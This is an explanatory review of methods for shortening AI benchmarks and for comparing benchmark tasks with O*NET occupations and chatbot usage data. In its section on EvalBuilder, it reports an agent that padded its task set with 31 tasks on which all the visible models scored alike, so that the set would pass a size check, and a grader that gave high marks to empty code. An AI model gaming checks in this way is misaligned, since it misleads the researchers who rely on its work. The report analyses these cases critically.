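A simple way to use past results is to keep questions of middling difficulty, which usually give the most information about a model. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) kept only tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70%. Across eight benchmarks, this removed 44 to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the agents' ranking, even for newer agents and for agents with different software around the model. In those two cases, predictions of the agents' actual scores were less reliable than predictions of their ranking.

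*tinyBenchmarks* groups questions that earlier models tended to get right or wrong together, and keeps representative questions from each group. Using 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions, it estimated models' full scores with an average error of less than two points.

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on 70 benchmarks. The table gives the average error in a model's estimated score, in percentage points. Anchor Points is another method that uses past results to pick representative questions, and BestRand is the researchers' own method.

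| Method | Text benchmarks, 2% kept | Text benchmarks, 10% kept | Text benchmarks, 50% kept | Agent benchmarks, 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | 7.68 | 6.78 | 4.72 | 7.84 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 7.45 | 3.26 | 1.45 | 5.96 |
| Random | 7.37 | 3.17 | 1.05 | 5.48 |
| BestRand | 6.27 | 2.67 | 0.85 | 4.82 |

Random selection did slightly better than tinyBenchmarks in all four columns. Its weakness is an occasional bad draw. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so a subset with too many easy questions raises every model's score at once. Ling and colleagues give the typical size of this shared error as

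s = σ × √((N − k) / (k × (N − 1))) × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / M)

where the benchmark has N questions, the subset has k, and M models take the test. The value σ is the standard deviation of a model's results across questions, and ρ is the average correlation between two models' results. Suppose a maker keeps 100 of 1,000 questions, with σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.4. With 50 models, s is about three points, and testing more models hardly reduces it.

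A shared error moves every model's score by the same amount, so it distorts the scores but not the ranking. The ranking depends on the error in the gap between two models' scores, which is typically 5.2 points under the same assumptions. If ρ were 0.8, the shared error would rise to 4.3 points, but the error in the gap would fall to 3.0. This helps explain why a subset can rank models well and still misstate their scores.

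BestRand uses a few models that are inexpensive to run to reduce the risk of drawing an unrepresentative subset. The benchmark maker runs these models on a random pool of questions, draws many random subsets from that pool, and keeps the subset on which the models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. The average gain over a single random draw is modest, but very large errors become much rarer.

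### Selecting from a similarity graph

Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, use only the text of the prompts. Their method has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so prompts with similar meanings are close together.
2. A program links every pair of prompts that are closer than a chosen threshold. The recommended threshold links roughly the closest 20% of pairs.
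3. Another program looks for the largest set of prompts with no links between them, which mathematicians call a maximum independent set.

If prompt 2 resembles both prompt 1 and prompt 3, but those two don't resemble each other, the method keeps 1 and 3 and drops 2. The threshold determines how many prompts remain, so the maker doesn't choose the number directly.

The researchers tested this with the results of 66 models on four benchmarks, including IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, and Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems. The table compares their recommended setting with the average of 1,000 random subsets of the same size.

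| Benchmark | Prompts kept | Rank correlation, graph | Rank correlation, random | Score error, graph | Score error, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 116 of 446 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 4.8 points | 3.0 points |
| IFEval | 200 of 541 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 2.7 points | 1.5 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 284 of 1,000 | 0.985 | 0.992 | 3.6 points | 1.7 points |
| Omni-MATH | 332 of 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 4.8 points | 1.6 points |

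Random sampling and the graph method both preserved the ranking well, but random subsets estimated the scores more accurately. The graph method changes the mix of subjects and difficulty, which can move all the models' scores in the same direction. On MMLU-Pro, it cut the share of mathematics from 12.5% to 6.4% and raised biology from 5.9% to 11.7%.

On the three benchmarks with category labels, the resulting mix was more even than in at least 92% of random subsets, although the method did not use the labels. This is useful for a benchmark maker who wants an even spread but has no labels, whereas one who has them can get any mix by setting quotas.

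Questions with similar text are also not interchangeable. Kjorvezir and colleagues paired each dropped prompt with the closest prompt that remained. On the three labelled benchmarks, models got the same result on both prompts 58 to 64% of the time, at most half a percentage point more often than for other pairs with the same category and difficulty. The method therefore removes questions on similar topics, each of which could still have added information about the models.

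Using past results didn't help much either. The researchers used Anchor Points to select questions based on 33 models' results, then tested the selection on the other 33 models. At the recommended threshold, the average rank correlation was 0.971 for Anchor Points, 0.979 for the graph method and 0.983 for random selection. Anchor Points had the highest correlation only for the smallest subsets, at 0.856, compared with 0.833 for the graph method and 0.845 for random selection.

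Rank correlation can be high even when the top of a leaderboard changes. With the mildest threshold, the correlation averaged 0.978 across all settings, but typically only about four of the top five models stayed in the top five. With the strictest threshold, which left about 11 prompts, the correlation was 0.672 and only about two of the five stayed.

*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) also warns that small subsets can match the overall ranking and still fail to separate models of similar ability. Ten well-chosen questions may be enough to roughly estimate a model's level. But by the sample-size formula used for models C and D, a test of 100 random questions can reliably detect only gaps of about ten points or more.

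### Selecting across 35 benchmarks

Text-based selection looks better when a few questions must represent many different benchmarks. In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) pooled 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks covering tool use, coding, instruction following, knowledge and mathematics. They collected results from 18 models and looked for a coreset, a small subset that represents the whole pool.

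Their method, facility location, gives each possible subset A a value:

f(A) = Σ (similarity between each prompt in the pool and the most similar prompt in A)

The value is high when every prompt in the pool has a close representative in the subset. The program adds one prompt at a time, always choosing the one that raises the value most. This guarantees at least 63% of the highest possible value. The similarities come from the text of each prompt and, where available, its reference answer or marking details.

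The researchers measured errors in scores, not rank correlations. The errors in the table are relative, so a 10% error on a true score of 50% is five percentage points. "By area" averages the errors in the five areas, and "overall" is the error in the combined score.

| Method | 80 prompts, by area | 80 prompts, overall | 200 prompts, by area | 200 prompts, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 14.1% | 5.0% | 11.3% | 5.3% |
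| Random | 21.3% | 8.4% | 17.4% | 7.9% |
| Prompts that best track the total score | 48.6% | 40.0% | 46.9% | 37.1% |
| Hardest prompts | 69.2% | 69.3% | 68.4% | 67.8% |

A shortened benchmark can estimate a model's overall score much more accurately than its scores in individual areas, because overestimates in one area cancel underestimates in another. A subset that overstates a model's coding score by ten points and understates its mathematics score by ten could still match the full benchmark's overall score, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how well the model does in either area.

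Facility location clearly beat random selection here, but random selection was a weak baseline. The full score gives each benchmark equal weight, while a random draw from the pool favours large benchmarks. Of 80 random prompts, about 16 would come from MMLU-Pro and most likely none from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. Yao and colleagues gave facility location a rule that spreads its choices across benchmarks. It still beat random selection without this rule, but a random draw with a quota for each benchmark would have been a stronger baseline.

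The method also used some past results, because the researchers tuned one of its settings on 12 models before testing it on the other six.

Other studies also suggest that careful selection matters most when the subset is very small. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which chooses whole benchmarks instead of single questions, found the largest benefit when only a few benchmarks could be included, and found random selection a reasonable fallback when many could. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) found that repeatedly adding the dataset least like those already chosen preserved rankings better than random selection, as long as the dataset descriptions captured meaningful differences.

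### Coverage and ranking are different goals

In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Jason Wang (2026) tested whether subsets that preserve a ranking also preserve breadth. He used the scores of 148 models on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, and built the subsets from whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

His measure of coverage is the share of the variation in models' scores across all 12 benchmarks that the selected ones explain. If two benchmarks' scores always rise and fall together, the second adds no coverage. Seven well-chosen benchmarks were enough for 90% coverage. This measure is narrower than coverage of a target distribution, because it ignores anything that none of the 12 benchmarks test.

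Jason Wang then drew 200 random subsets of six benchmarks and calculated each subset's coverage and how closely its ranking of the models matched the ranking from all 12. The correlation between the two was only 0.09 (p = 0.19), so knowing how well a subset reproduced the ranking was almost no help in predicting its coverage.

A subset can still do well on both goals. All 200 subsets were also the same size, so their coverage may not have varied much, which would weaken any correlation. Choosing two benchmarks for coverage gave a rank correlation of 0.71 with the full ranking, compared with 0.53 for random pairs. With seven benchmarks, choosing for coverage no longer helped (0.77, compared with 0.79 for random sets).

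A set chosen only to reproduce a ranking can leave out whole subjects. Suppose a benchmark is 80% programming and 20% law, and the existing models that are better at programming are also better at law. The programming questions alone would then rank these models correctly, so someone shortening the benchmark might drop the law questions.

| Model | Programming | Law | Full benchmark | Programming questions only |
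|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 85% | 89% | 90% |
| Q | 80% | 75% | 79% | 80% |
| R | 70% | 65% | 69% | 70% |
| New model | 82% | 40% | 73.6% | 82% |

The short version ranks P, Q and R correctly but puts the new model above Q, when it should be more than five points below it. The maker could not have foreseen this error from the first three models' results.

Yao and colleagues observed this narrowing: the prompts that best tracked the total score tended to come from a single benchmark, which helps explain the very large errors.

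The full ranking may also be less dependable than it looks. Jason Wang randomly split the 12 benchmarks into two halves 500 times, and in 92% of the splits a different model came first in each half. A short set that reproduces one of these rankings therefore also depends on which benchmarks the makers happened to include in the full set.

### EvalBuilder: writing new tasks to match a ranking

Long agent tasks are expensive to run even in small numbers, so Zhu and colleagues tested whether AI agents could write cheaper tasks that produce the same model rankings. The agents tried to match the rankings from SWE-bench Verified (500 software repair tasks) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks). Each agent had up to 16 hours to write about 50 new tasks and a program to grade them.

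The agents could see the original scores and work records of seven "visible" models and test their new tasks on those models. The researchers held back three others: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. After each agent submitted its benchmark, the researchers collected new answers from all ten models.

The main measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of model pairs that the new tasks put in the same order as the original benchmark. Guessing would give about 50%. The other measures are rank correlation, the error in the scores, and whether the new tasks spread the models' scores as widely as the original did.

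| Original benchmark | Agent that wrote the tasks | Pairs of visible models | Pairs with a held-out model | All pairs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 62% | 75% | 69% | 0.47 |
| Terminal-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67% | 58% | 62% | 0.30 |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-5.2 | 38% | 58% | 49% | 0.04 |
| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 52% | 42% | 47% | −0.06 |
| Terminal-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57% | 33% | 44% | −0.18 |
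| SWE-bench | GPT-5.4 | 55% | 68% | 62% | 0.29 |
| SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | 68% | 60% | 0.59 |
| SWE-bench | GLM-5.2 | 55% | 59% | 57% | 0.19 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55% | 32% | 43% | 0.14 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 14% | 40% | −0.19 |

The ten results average 56% for pairs of visible models and 51% for pairs with a held-out model, which is close to guessing. Even the best overall result, 69%, could be luck. If the tasks ranked ten models at random, pairwise accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 12 points, and 69% was the highest of ten results.

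Zhu and colleagues call the agents' ability promising but limited, and say that the new benchmarks cannot yet replace the originals. The evidence for the second claim is much stronger. The new benchmarks' small size may be part of the problem, because a score near 50% on 50 pass-or-fail tasks has a standard error of seven points, which is too large to separate similar models.

Accurate scores did not guarantee a good ranking. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's version of SWE-bench had the smallest average score error, three points, but put only 43% of model pairs in the right order. The agent had found nine tasks on which the visible models' scores matched their original scores. When the system rejected that set as too small, the agent added 31 tasks on which, by its own account, all the visible models scored the same.

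Pairwise accuracy on the visible models reached 90% while the agent was working, but fell to 55% when the researchers collected fresh answers from the same models. The agent had probably fitted its benchmark to chance features of the first set of answers.

Some marking programs were also faulty. One written by GPT-5.4 gave high marks to an empty function surrounded by the right keywords and padding. Another had only six scoring rules, so any non-empty answer to a task they didn't cover received 0.1 out of 1, correct or not.

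Selecting from existing tasks seems much safer than writing new ones. *cua-speedrun* (2026) chose 50 tasks from OSWorld, a test of whether agents can operate a computer, and measured a rank correlation of 0.983 on models left out of the selection. Its models and tasks differ from EvalBuilder's, so the two figures are only loosely comparable. Each existing task also takes as long to run as before, so this approach saves money only by using fewer tasks.

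### A procedure for shortening a benchmark

The maker **sets the number of questions for each category** before looking at which questions separate models. Each category's share can match its weight in the full benchmark. A small category can have extra questions, as long as the total score still uses the intended weights.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) illustrates why quotas should come first. At least 95% of the tested systems passed each of 28 tasks, and 26 of those were about resisting unsafe pressure or reporting misconduct. If tasks too easy to separate models had been deleted, almost all the deleted tasks would have been on those two subjects. The benchmark's short version instead has 40 tasks, five for each of its eight dimensions.

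Within each category, choosing questions at random is a good default when the quota is large. When the quota is small, the benchmark maker can draw many random subsets and use a few cheap models to reject unrepresentative ones, as BestRand does, or apply facility location. Keeping only questions of medium difficulty is reasonable if readers just need a ranking, but the score will no longer estimate the full benchmark's score.

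Before selecting prompts, the benchmark's maker should set aside some models, including newer ones and ones from other developers, and then compare their results on the short and full versions. The comparison should cover each category and the closest pairs of leading models, not just the overall rank correlation. It should also include random subsets with the same quotas, to show whether the selection method does better than random selection.

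To test the 40-task set, its developers repeatedly chose tasks using half of their 25 sets of results and checked the selection on the other half. The average rank correlation was 0.89 and the average score error was 3.3 points. When they used the same results for choosing and testing, the correlation was 0.94. Any balanced subset of that size preserved most of the ranking, so careful selection mainly made the scores more accurate.

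If the short set passes, the maker should publish the list of questions and the selection settings before scoring new models, because someone who can adjust the settings afterwards could pick a subset that favours one model. The maker should also occasionally run the full benchmark on some new models. A model with an unusual mix of strengths, such as one that is good at programming but poor at law, may reveal a gap in the short set that earlier models did not.

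## Comparing benchmark questions with the range of professional work

A shortened benchmark can at best represent the full one, and the full one may represent only a small part of what people do at work. To measure how large that part is, researchers sort both the questions and the work into the same categories and compare the share of each that falls in every category. They usually take the categories from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations.

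### Mapping questions to O\*NET

O\*NET divides work by occupation and also by activity. Its occupations fall into 23 job families, such as management or legal work, and each occupation has its own list of tasks. Accountants, for example, prepare adjusting journal entries. Different occupations can share the same activity. An accountant and a nurse have few tasks in common, but both record information. Tomlinson and colleagues explain that O\*NET links its tasks to about 2,000 detailed activities, which it groups into 332 intermediate activities and then into the 41 general activities.

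The comparison takes four steps:

1. A language model reads each prompt alongside the list of categories and picks every category that applies.
2. The researcher divides the number of matches in each category by the total number of matches, which gives the benchmark's shares.
3. The researcher estimates each category's share of real work from employment statistics.
4. The researcher compares the two sets of shares.

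The third step requires a choice of weights. Employment weights count the workers in each job family. Pay weights multiply the number of workers by their typical salary, so a well-paid job counts for more. Frequency weights suit activities, because most jobs involve many of them:

share of work = Σ (workers in an occupation × share of their time spent on the activity) / all workers

The time shares are the hardest part to estimate. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses estimates based on O\*NET's surveys of how relevant each task is to a job and how often workers do it. A plain average over an occupation's tasks would give a yearly report the same weight as a daily one.

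The table shows an invented economy of 100 workers and a benchmark that someone might use to represent it. Programmers spend 20% of their time reading and writing documents, managers 40% and cleaners 5%.

| | Workers | Salary | Share of employment | Share of pay | Share of document work | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 10 | $120,000 | 10% | 17% | 12% | 80% |
| Managers | 30 | $120,000 | 30% | 50% | 71% | 15% |
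| Cleaners | 60 | $40,000 | 60% | 33% | 18% | 5% |

A simple measure of the match is the overlap, which is the sum across all rows of the smaller of the benchmark's share and the work's share. A perfect match would give 100%. The overlap is 30% with employment weights (10 + 15 + 5) and 37% with pay weights. The benchmark has too much programming under all three sets of weights, but the largest gap is in cleaning under employment weights and in management under the other two.

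### Agent benchmarks and the US labour market

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with 1,016 US occupations. Each benchmark tests agents, which are systems that work step by step in an environment such as a web browser or a code repository. The comparison therefore excludes ordinary question sets like MMLU.

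GPT-5 mapped a sample of 10,288 tasks. For the larger benchmarks, the researchers added tasks in batches of five until new batches brought in few new categories, and most contributed 300 tasks. Three of them (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) hold 68% of all tasks but only 14% of the sample. Sampling this way stops large sets of nearly identical tasks from dominating the results. However, SWE-bench, a well-known test of software repair, counts no more than WebShop, a test of online shopping, so the resulting shares don't show how much attention developers pay to each benchmark.

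The paper gives two accounts of how people checked the mapping. The main text reports 90 randomly chosen examples, with about 90% agreement between people and the model. The appendix reports 20 examples from each benchmark, with 92% agreement on job families and 93% on activities. According to the appendix, the annotators graded the model's labels instead of choosing their own, which probably made agreement more likely.

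Tomlinson and colleagues faced a similar problem when they mapped chatbot conversations to the 332 intermediate activities. They compared their model's labels with human labels on 195 conversations using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.51 between two people and 0.40 between people and the model. Raw agreement was well over 90% because most activities clearly don't apply to any given conversation. The boundaries between activities are often unclear, so large differences between categories are more trustworthy than small ones.

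Wang and colleagues found that benchmark tasks were overwhelmingly concentrated in computing and mathematics, which they say accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Anthropic (2026) puts the same job family at 4% in its June Economic Index report. Both cite the same federal survey, so they may have counted different sets of occupations. With the lower figure, the mismatch between benchmark tasks and employment would be even larger.

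Some other job families involve mostly digital work but hardly appear in the benchmarks.

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

These shares are out of 19,179 examples, nearly twice the number of sampled tasks, probably because one task can count in several job families. By that count, only about 60 examples across all 43 benchmarks are legal. Even if an agent attempted all of them, its success rate would have a standard error of more than six percentage points.

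The estimates of digital work are rough. A language model labelled each O\*NET task either digital or physical. Calming an angry client or persuading a board fits neither label well, and managers do a lot of this work, so the 88% figure is a poor guide to how much of a manager's job an agent could attempt. But even if the true digital share were half as large, management would still be badly under-represented, since it makes up 7% of US employment by Anthropic's count.

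The benchmarks also concentrate on two of the 41 activities, "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers". They contain very little on activities that involve other people, although these are part of almost every job. Wang and colleagues emphasize that the two most covered activities together account for less than 5% of employment, but their separate figures, 3.1% and 2.4%, add up to 5.5%.

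Neither total means much, because both weight activities by O\*NET's importance ratings instead of by time. If all 41 activities were equally important in every job, each would get 2.4%, so shares of 2.4% and 3.1% are close to what any activity would get. Estimates based on frequency vary far more between activities. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that handling objects and general physical activity alone make up 23% of US labour. The evidence that the benchmarks favour two activities is sound, but the claim that those activities are a tiny part of work depends on the weights.

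Wang and colleagues suggest that convenience explains the skew, because benchmark makers prefer tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the pattern. A program can test repaired software by running it, but there is no equivalent test for a reorganization plan.

### Why high coverage can hide a skew

The same study reports that the benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 activities (85.4%). A job family counts as covered after a single example, so coverage can be high even when the questions poorly match the distribution of employment. The invented benchmark above covers all three of its occupations but has only a 30% overlap with employment.

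The table converts the published percentages for several benchmarks into numbers of categories. GDPval is a set of tasks based on professionals' work, GAIA tests general assistants, and TheAgentCompany simulates a small company.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Job families reached | Activities reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 11 of 23 | 24 of 41 |
| GAIA | 466 | 11 of 23 | 11 of 41 |
| TheAgentCompany | 175 | 7 of 23 | 23 of 41 |
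| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 3 of 23 | 7 of 41 |
| WebShop | 12,251 | 2 of 23 | 5 of 41 |
| All 43 together | 72,342 | 13 of 23 | 35 of 41 |

GDPval covers 11 job families, more than five times as many as WebShop, with less than 2% as many tasks. The other 42 benchmarks together add only two more. Most of the figures for large benchmarks come from samples, so the full sets may cover a few more categories, but adding more tasks of the same kind does little to increase coverage.

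Coverage is still useful for finding complete gaps, such as the ten job families that have no examples at all.

A benchmark can give a field the right share of tasks and still use unrealistic ones. Wang and colleagues distinguish a task's relevance to a field from how well it represents the field, since many benchmarks simplify the work. They found that 27.0% of tasks needed only one activity, while 32.6% needed four or more. They also measured complexity by counting the steps in records of agents' work. Outside computing, business and office tasks, most of the work had a complexity of six or less. One example at level six is looking up a software interface's documentation to see what the interface can do. A benchmark could contain many legal tasks of that complexity and still be a poor test of whether an agent could handle a case.

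### Mappings for banking and business

A bank choosing a model is concerned with only some of the kinds of work done in the economy. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) sorts 452 published benchmarks into O\*NET's 41 general activities, then combines the activities into 38 areas of banking. Its data cover 288 models. Hudson, who works at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, argues that a bank can't easily run its own tests on every new model, partly because each model would first need a security review.

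The benchmarks covered processing information and making decisions most heavily. None covered physical or managerial activities. The lack of physical ones matters little to a bank choosing a chatbot, but the lack of managerial ones matters more because banks employ many managers.

This mapping assigns whole benchmarks to activities according to what each benchmark mainly measures, whereas Wang and colleagues mapped individual tasks. Whole-benchmark mapping is less likely to count an activity as covered because of a single question, but it can still overstate coverage. The 452 benchmarks have 1,750 assignments, or almost four each. MMLU counts towards three activities, including "Judging the Qualities of Objects, Services, or People", although answering multiple-choice exam questions is weak evidence that a model can judge the quality of a service.

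The scores for different activities also rely on much of the same evidence. A good MMLU result raises a model's ratings in all three of those activities, and a bank could mistake this for three separate signs of strength.

Hudson weights each benchmark by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1, which reflect how widely the top models' scores are spread, what share of recent models have a score, and how new those models are. A benchmark rated 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of only 0.054, despite separating the best models well. This method reduces the influence of saturated tests, but, as Hudson acknowledges, it also gives little weight to a specialist compliance test that few developers report. The weights therefore partly reflect the skew in what developers choose to publish, even though the method's categories come from banking.

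BusinessCaseBench instead draws its questions from professional education. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, built it from 238 business school cases, which are detailed accounts of decisions that a real or fictional firm faced. Its 615 questions cover 18 disciplines. One asks whether a hospital should promote a brilliant doctor who works badly with others. A language model marks each answer against a checklist based on the instructor's solution.

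How much of O\*NET these questions cover depends on the level of detail.

| Level of O\*NET | Activities at that level | Reached by BusinessCaseBench | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 41 | 24 | 59% |
| Intermediate | 332 | 55 | 17% |
| Detailed | about 2,000 | 108 | about 5% |

Reporting only the first row could make the benchmark look about ten times as broad as reporting only the last. Both rows are correct, so a coverage figure should always include the number of categories used to calculate it.

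Only 29 of the 55 intermediate activities had at least three questions. One had 117, while several had exactly three. The models scored lowest on identifying business opportunities, at 70.9%, but that result comes from four questions. This is too few to conclude that models are bad at the activity, though the low score is a reason to write more questions on it.

Patel and colleagues also estimate coverage for each occupation, which is more useful to an employer. Suppose a lawyer spends 40% of the week on research, 30% on drafting, and 30% with clients or in court. A benchmark that tests research and drafting covers 70% of that job, even if it misses many other occupations. The researchers publish these estimates next to their predictions of AI's effect on each occupation and advise people to read the two together, since a high score means little for a job whose main activities the benchmark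 barely tests.

Their labels also explain very little about which questions are hard. Discipline and question type together accounted for only 5.1% of the variation in scores between questions, while the case a question came from accounted for about 22%. A benchmark maker could therefore match the shares of different kinds of work perfectly and still get a misleading score by choosing unusually easy cases. Choosing cases at random within each category would help.

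### What people use AI for

Benchmarks can also be compared with records of chatbot use, which show what people already use AI for. Researchers have mapped these records to O\*NET in the same way, and the resulting distribution differs greatly from that of employment.

| Kind of work | Share of US work | Share of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 4% of employment | About 30% of Claude use |
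| Management | 7% of employment | 4% of Claude sessions |
| Getting information, and making decisions and solving problems | 6% of labour | More than a quarter of Copilot users' goals |
| Handling objects and general physical activity | 23% of labour | Almost none of Copilot use |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's June report. The others come from Counts and colleagues, who classified 105,000 conversations from February 2026 with M365 Copilot Chat, Microsoft's workplace chatbot. People use it mainly for work, so the sample contains much less personal chat than data from consumer services.

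A benchmark full of programming tasks is much closer to the mix of tasks people use Claude for than to the mix of jobs people hold. This resemblance may be partly circular, because developers train and test their models heavily on programming, which makes the models good at it and leads programmers to use them more. Matching a benchmark to that use would then confirm the developers' earlier priorities.

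The records also depend on the product. According to Tomlinson and colleagues, ChatGPT users do relatively more writing, while Claude users do more coding and mathematics. Counts and colleagues found that Copilot users asked for more help with decisions and data analysis than ChatGPT users, who did more creative work. According to the March Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026), the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24% to 19% of conversations in about three months, partly because programmers had moved to another Anthropic product. A benchmark based on Claude.ai alone would therefore have come to include less programming, even though programmers still relied heavily on Claude.

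Mapping by task can also hide who uses the product. Managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. The survey isn't a representative sample of users, but the gap suggests that managers use Claude mostly for other things, such as writing and analysis. A benchmark for managers should probably include those tasks too, even though many of them would fall under other occupations in O\*NET.

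O\*NET causes some of the mismatch. Writing and editing account for more than 20% of what Copilot users do, far more than their estimated share of work in banking, consulting or manufacturing. Counts and colleagues think the gap arises because O\*NET lists editing as an activity for only a few jobs, such as copy editors, whereas almost everyone with a desk job edits something. A benchmark maker who followed O\*NET strictly would include too little editing. Tomlinson and colleagues add that O\*NET reflects American workplaces, may lag behind changes in them, and leaves out unpaid work such as running a home.

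Data on AI use is a poor substitute for employment data because it misses work that people haven't given to AI. Counts and colleagues compared the intermediate work activities in three industries with those in Copilot conversations.

| Industry | Activities in the industry | Missing from Copilot use | Estimated share of work that is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 238 | 140 | 36.6% |
| Consulting | 315 | 217 | 46.9% |
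| Manufacturing | 295 | 199 | 56.7% |

"Missing" here means below 0.05% of use, so some of these activities do occur in small numbers. Assembling products is missing because it is physical work. Negotiating contracts, which is missing in banking, is a better candidate for a benchmark because an agent could plausibly help with it, but a test set drawn only from Copilot logs would contain almost no examples of it.

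*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope et al., 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers about which of their tasks they would like AI to do. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation made up only 1.26% of Claude.ai use in the winter of 2024–25. The researchers see this as a sign that use lags behind need. But ten occupations are only about 1% of those in O\*NET, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people they employ. Still, workers' wishes are a fourth possible target for a benchmark, and benchmark makers can't learn them from chatbot logs.

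Mouchel and colleagues treat Claude use as helpful but imperfect evidence of what AI can do. Only 7.6% of the tasks they matched had any recorded use in the measure they took from Anthropic. A zero could mean that AI can't help, that workers haven't tried it, or that they use another product, as lawyers often do. The measure can also reflect old assumptions about AI's abilities, because it sets a task to zero if GPT-4 rated it in 2023 as one that AI couldn't speed up much, even if people now regularly do it with Claude.

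Employment has the opposite weakness, since it includes large amounts of physical work, and removing the physical tasks requires a judgement about which tasks count as digital. Counts and colleagues expect Copilot use to grow in activities that now make up a smaller share of Copilot use than of the workforce's work. That may happen, but AI use need not end up in the same proportions as employment, because models may remain much more helpful for some activities than for others.

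The right comparison, like the right weights for a score, depends on the claim being made. A general claim that a model can "do professional work" needs more than one comparison, because a benchmark can closely match how people currently use models and still omit most of an occupation's work.

### Whether programming can stand in for other work

Developers can defend a benchmark made mostly of programming or hard academic questions without claiming that it resembles ordinary work. They can argue that if one general ability determines how well a model does at every task, any demanding questions will rank models correctly, so developers may as well use those that are easiest to mark. Wang and colleagues mention a more direct argument for programming, which is that agents can write software to carry out tasks in many other fields.

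Some evidence supports the defence. Very different benchmarks often produce similar rankings, as MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena did. Patel and colleagues gave BusinessCaseBench to four OpenAI models released over about two years, and the average score rose from 63.9% for GPT-4 Turbo to 80.7% for GPT-4.1, 84.9% for GPT-5 and 87.2% for GPT-5.4. Scores rose by 29.0 points on numerical questions and 20.8 on non-numerical ones, and by ten points or more in all 12 disciplines with at least 15 questions. Models also improved rapidly at mathematics and programming during those years, so scores in those subjects would have correctly predicted that the newer models would be better at business analysis.

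In a similar case from medicine, Patel and colleagues recall that many people took high scores on the US medical licensing exam as evidence of clinical reasoning, although the exam is multiple-choice. When researchers later tested models on difficult diagnostic cases from a medical journal, the best ones also did well, so the exam scores had been some indication of clinical reasoning, at least about written cases.

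A model can be stronger at programming without being stronger at business. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic promoted particularly for software engineering, scored 88.0% on BusinessCaseBench, while the much smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4%. When an answer had to satisfy every item on the checklist to count, Fable 5 led by 50.9% to 49.6%, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Patel and colleagues provisionally conclude that optimizing a model for software engineering doesn't necessarily make it better at this kind of work.

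This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the test may have been unable to show a difference between them. With partial credit, both models score fairly close to the top of the scale. The stricter measure leaves more room for a difference, but an excellent answer can fail it by omitting a point that the instructor happened to include. A small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately (0.54) with human scores on ten answers that three people had marked. The test also allowed no tools or follow-up questions, so it couldn't show any advantage Fable 5 has in longer tasks.

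Other results suggest that models have more than one kind of ability. Jason Wang needed seven of 12 benchmarks to explain 90% of the variation in scores. One or two would have been enough if a single ability explained nearly all of that variation and the scores had little noise. On HLE-Diamond, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied on reasoning questions but were eight points apart on knowledge. That gap would matter to a lawyer who needs accurate recall of obscure rules, and a test of reasoning alone would not reveal it.

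A high correlation between two benchmarks is also weaker evidence than it seems when the models differ greatly in age or size. The table shows six invented models.

| Model | Programming | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Older model 1 | 40% | 35% |
| Older model 2 | 50% | 45% |
| Older model 3 | 60% | 55% |
| Newer model 1 | 88% | 84% |
| Newer model 2 | 90% | 80% |
| Newer model 3 | 92% | 76% |

Across all six models, the correlation between programming and law scores is 0.98, but almost all of it comes from the large gap between the two generations. A law firm would consider buying only the newer models, and among these, the model with the highest programming score has the lowest law score. A study that reports correlations should therefore also report them for the leading models alone, although those correlations will be uncertain with so few models.

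Correlation also doesn't measure how well models perform. If every model's law score were exactly half its programming score, the correlation would be 1, and a programming score of 90% would go with a law score of 45%. The model with the highest programming score would also be the best for legal work, but anyone who used that score to estimate its legal accuracy would get double the true figure.

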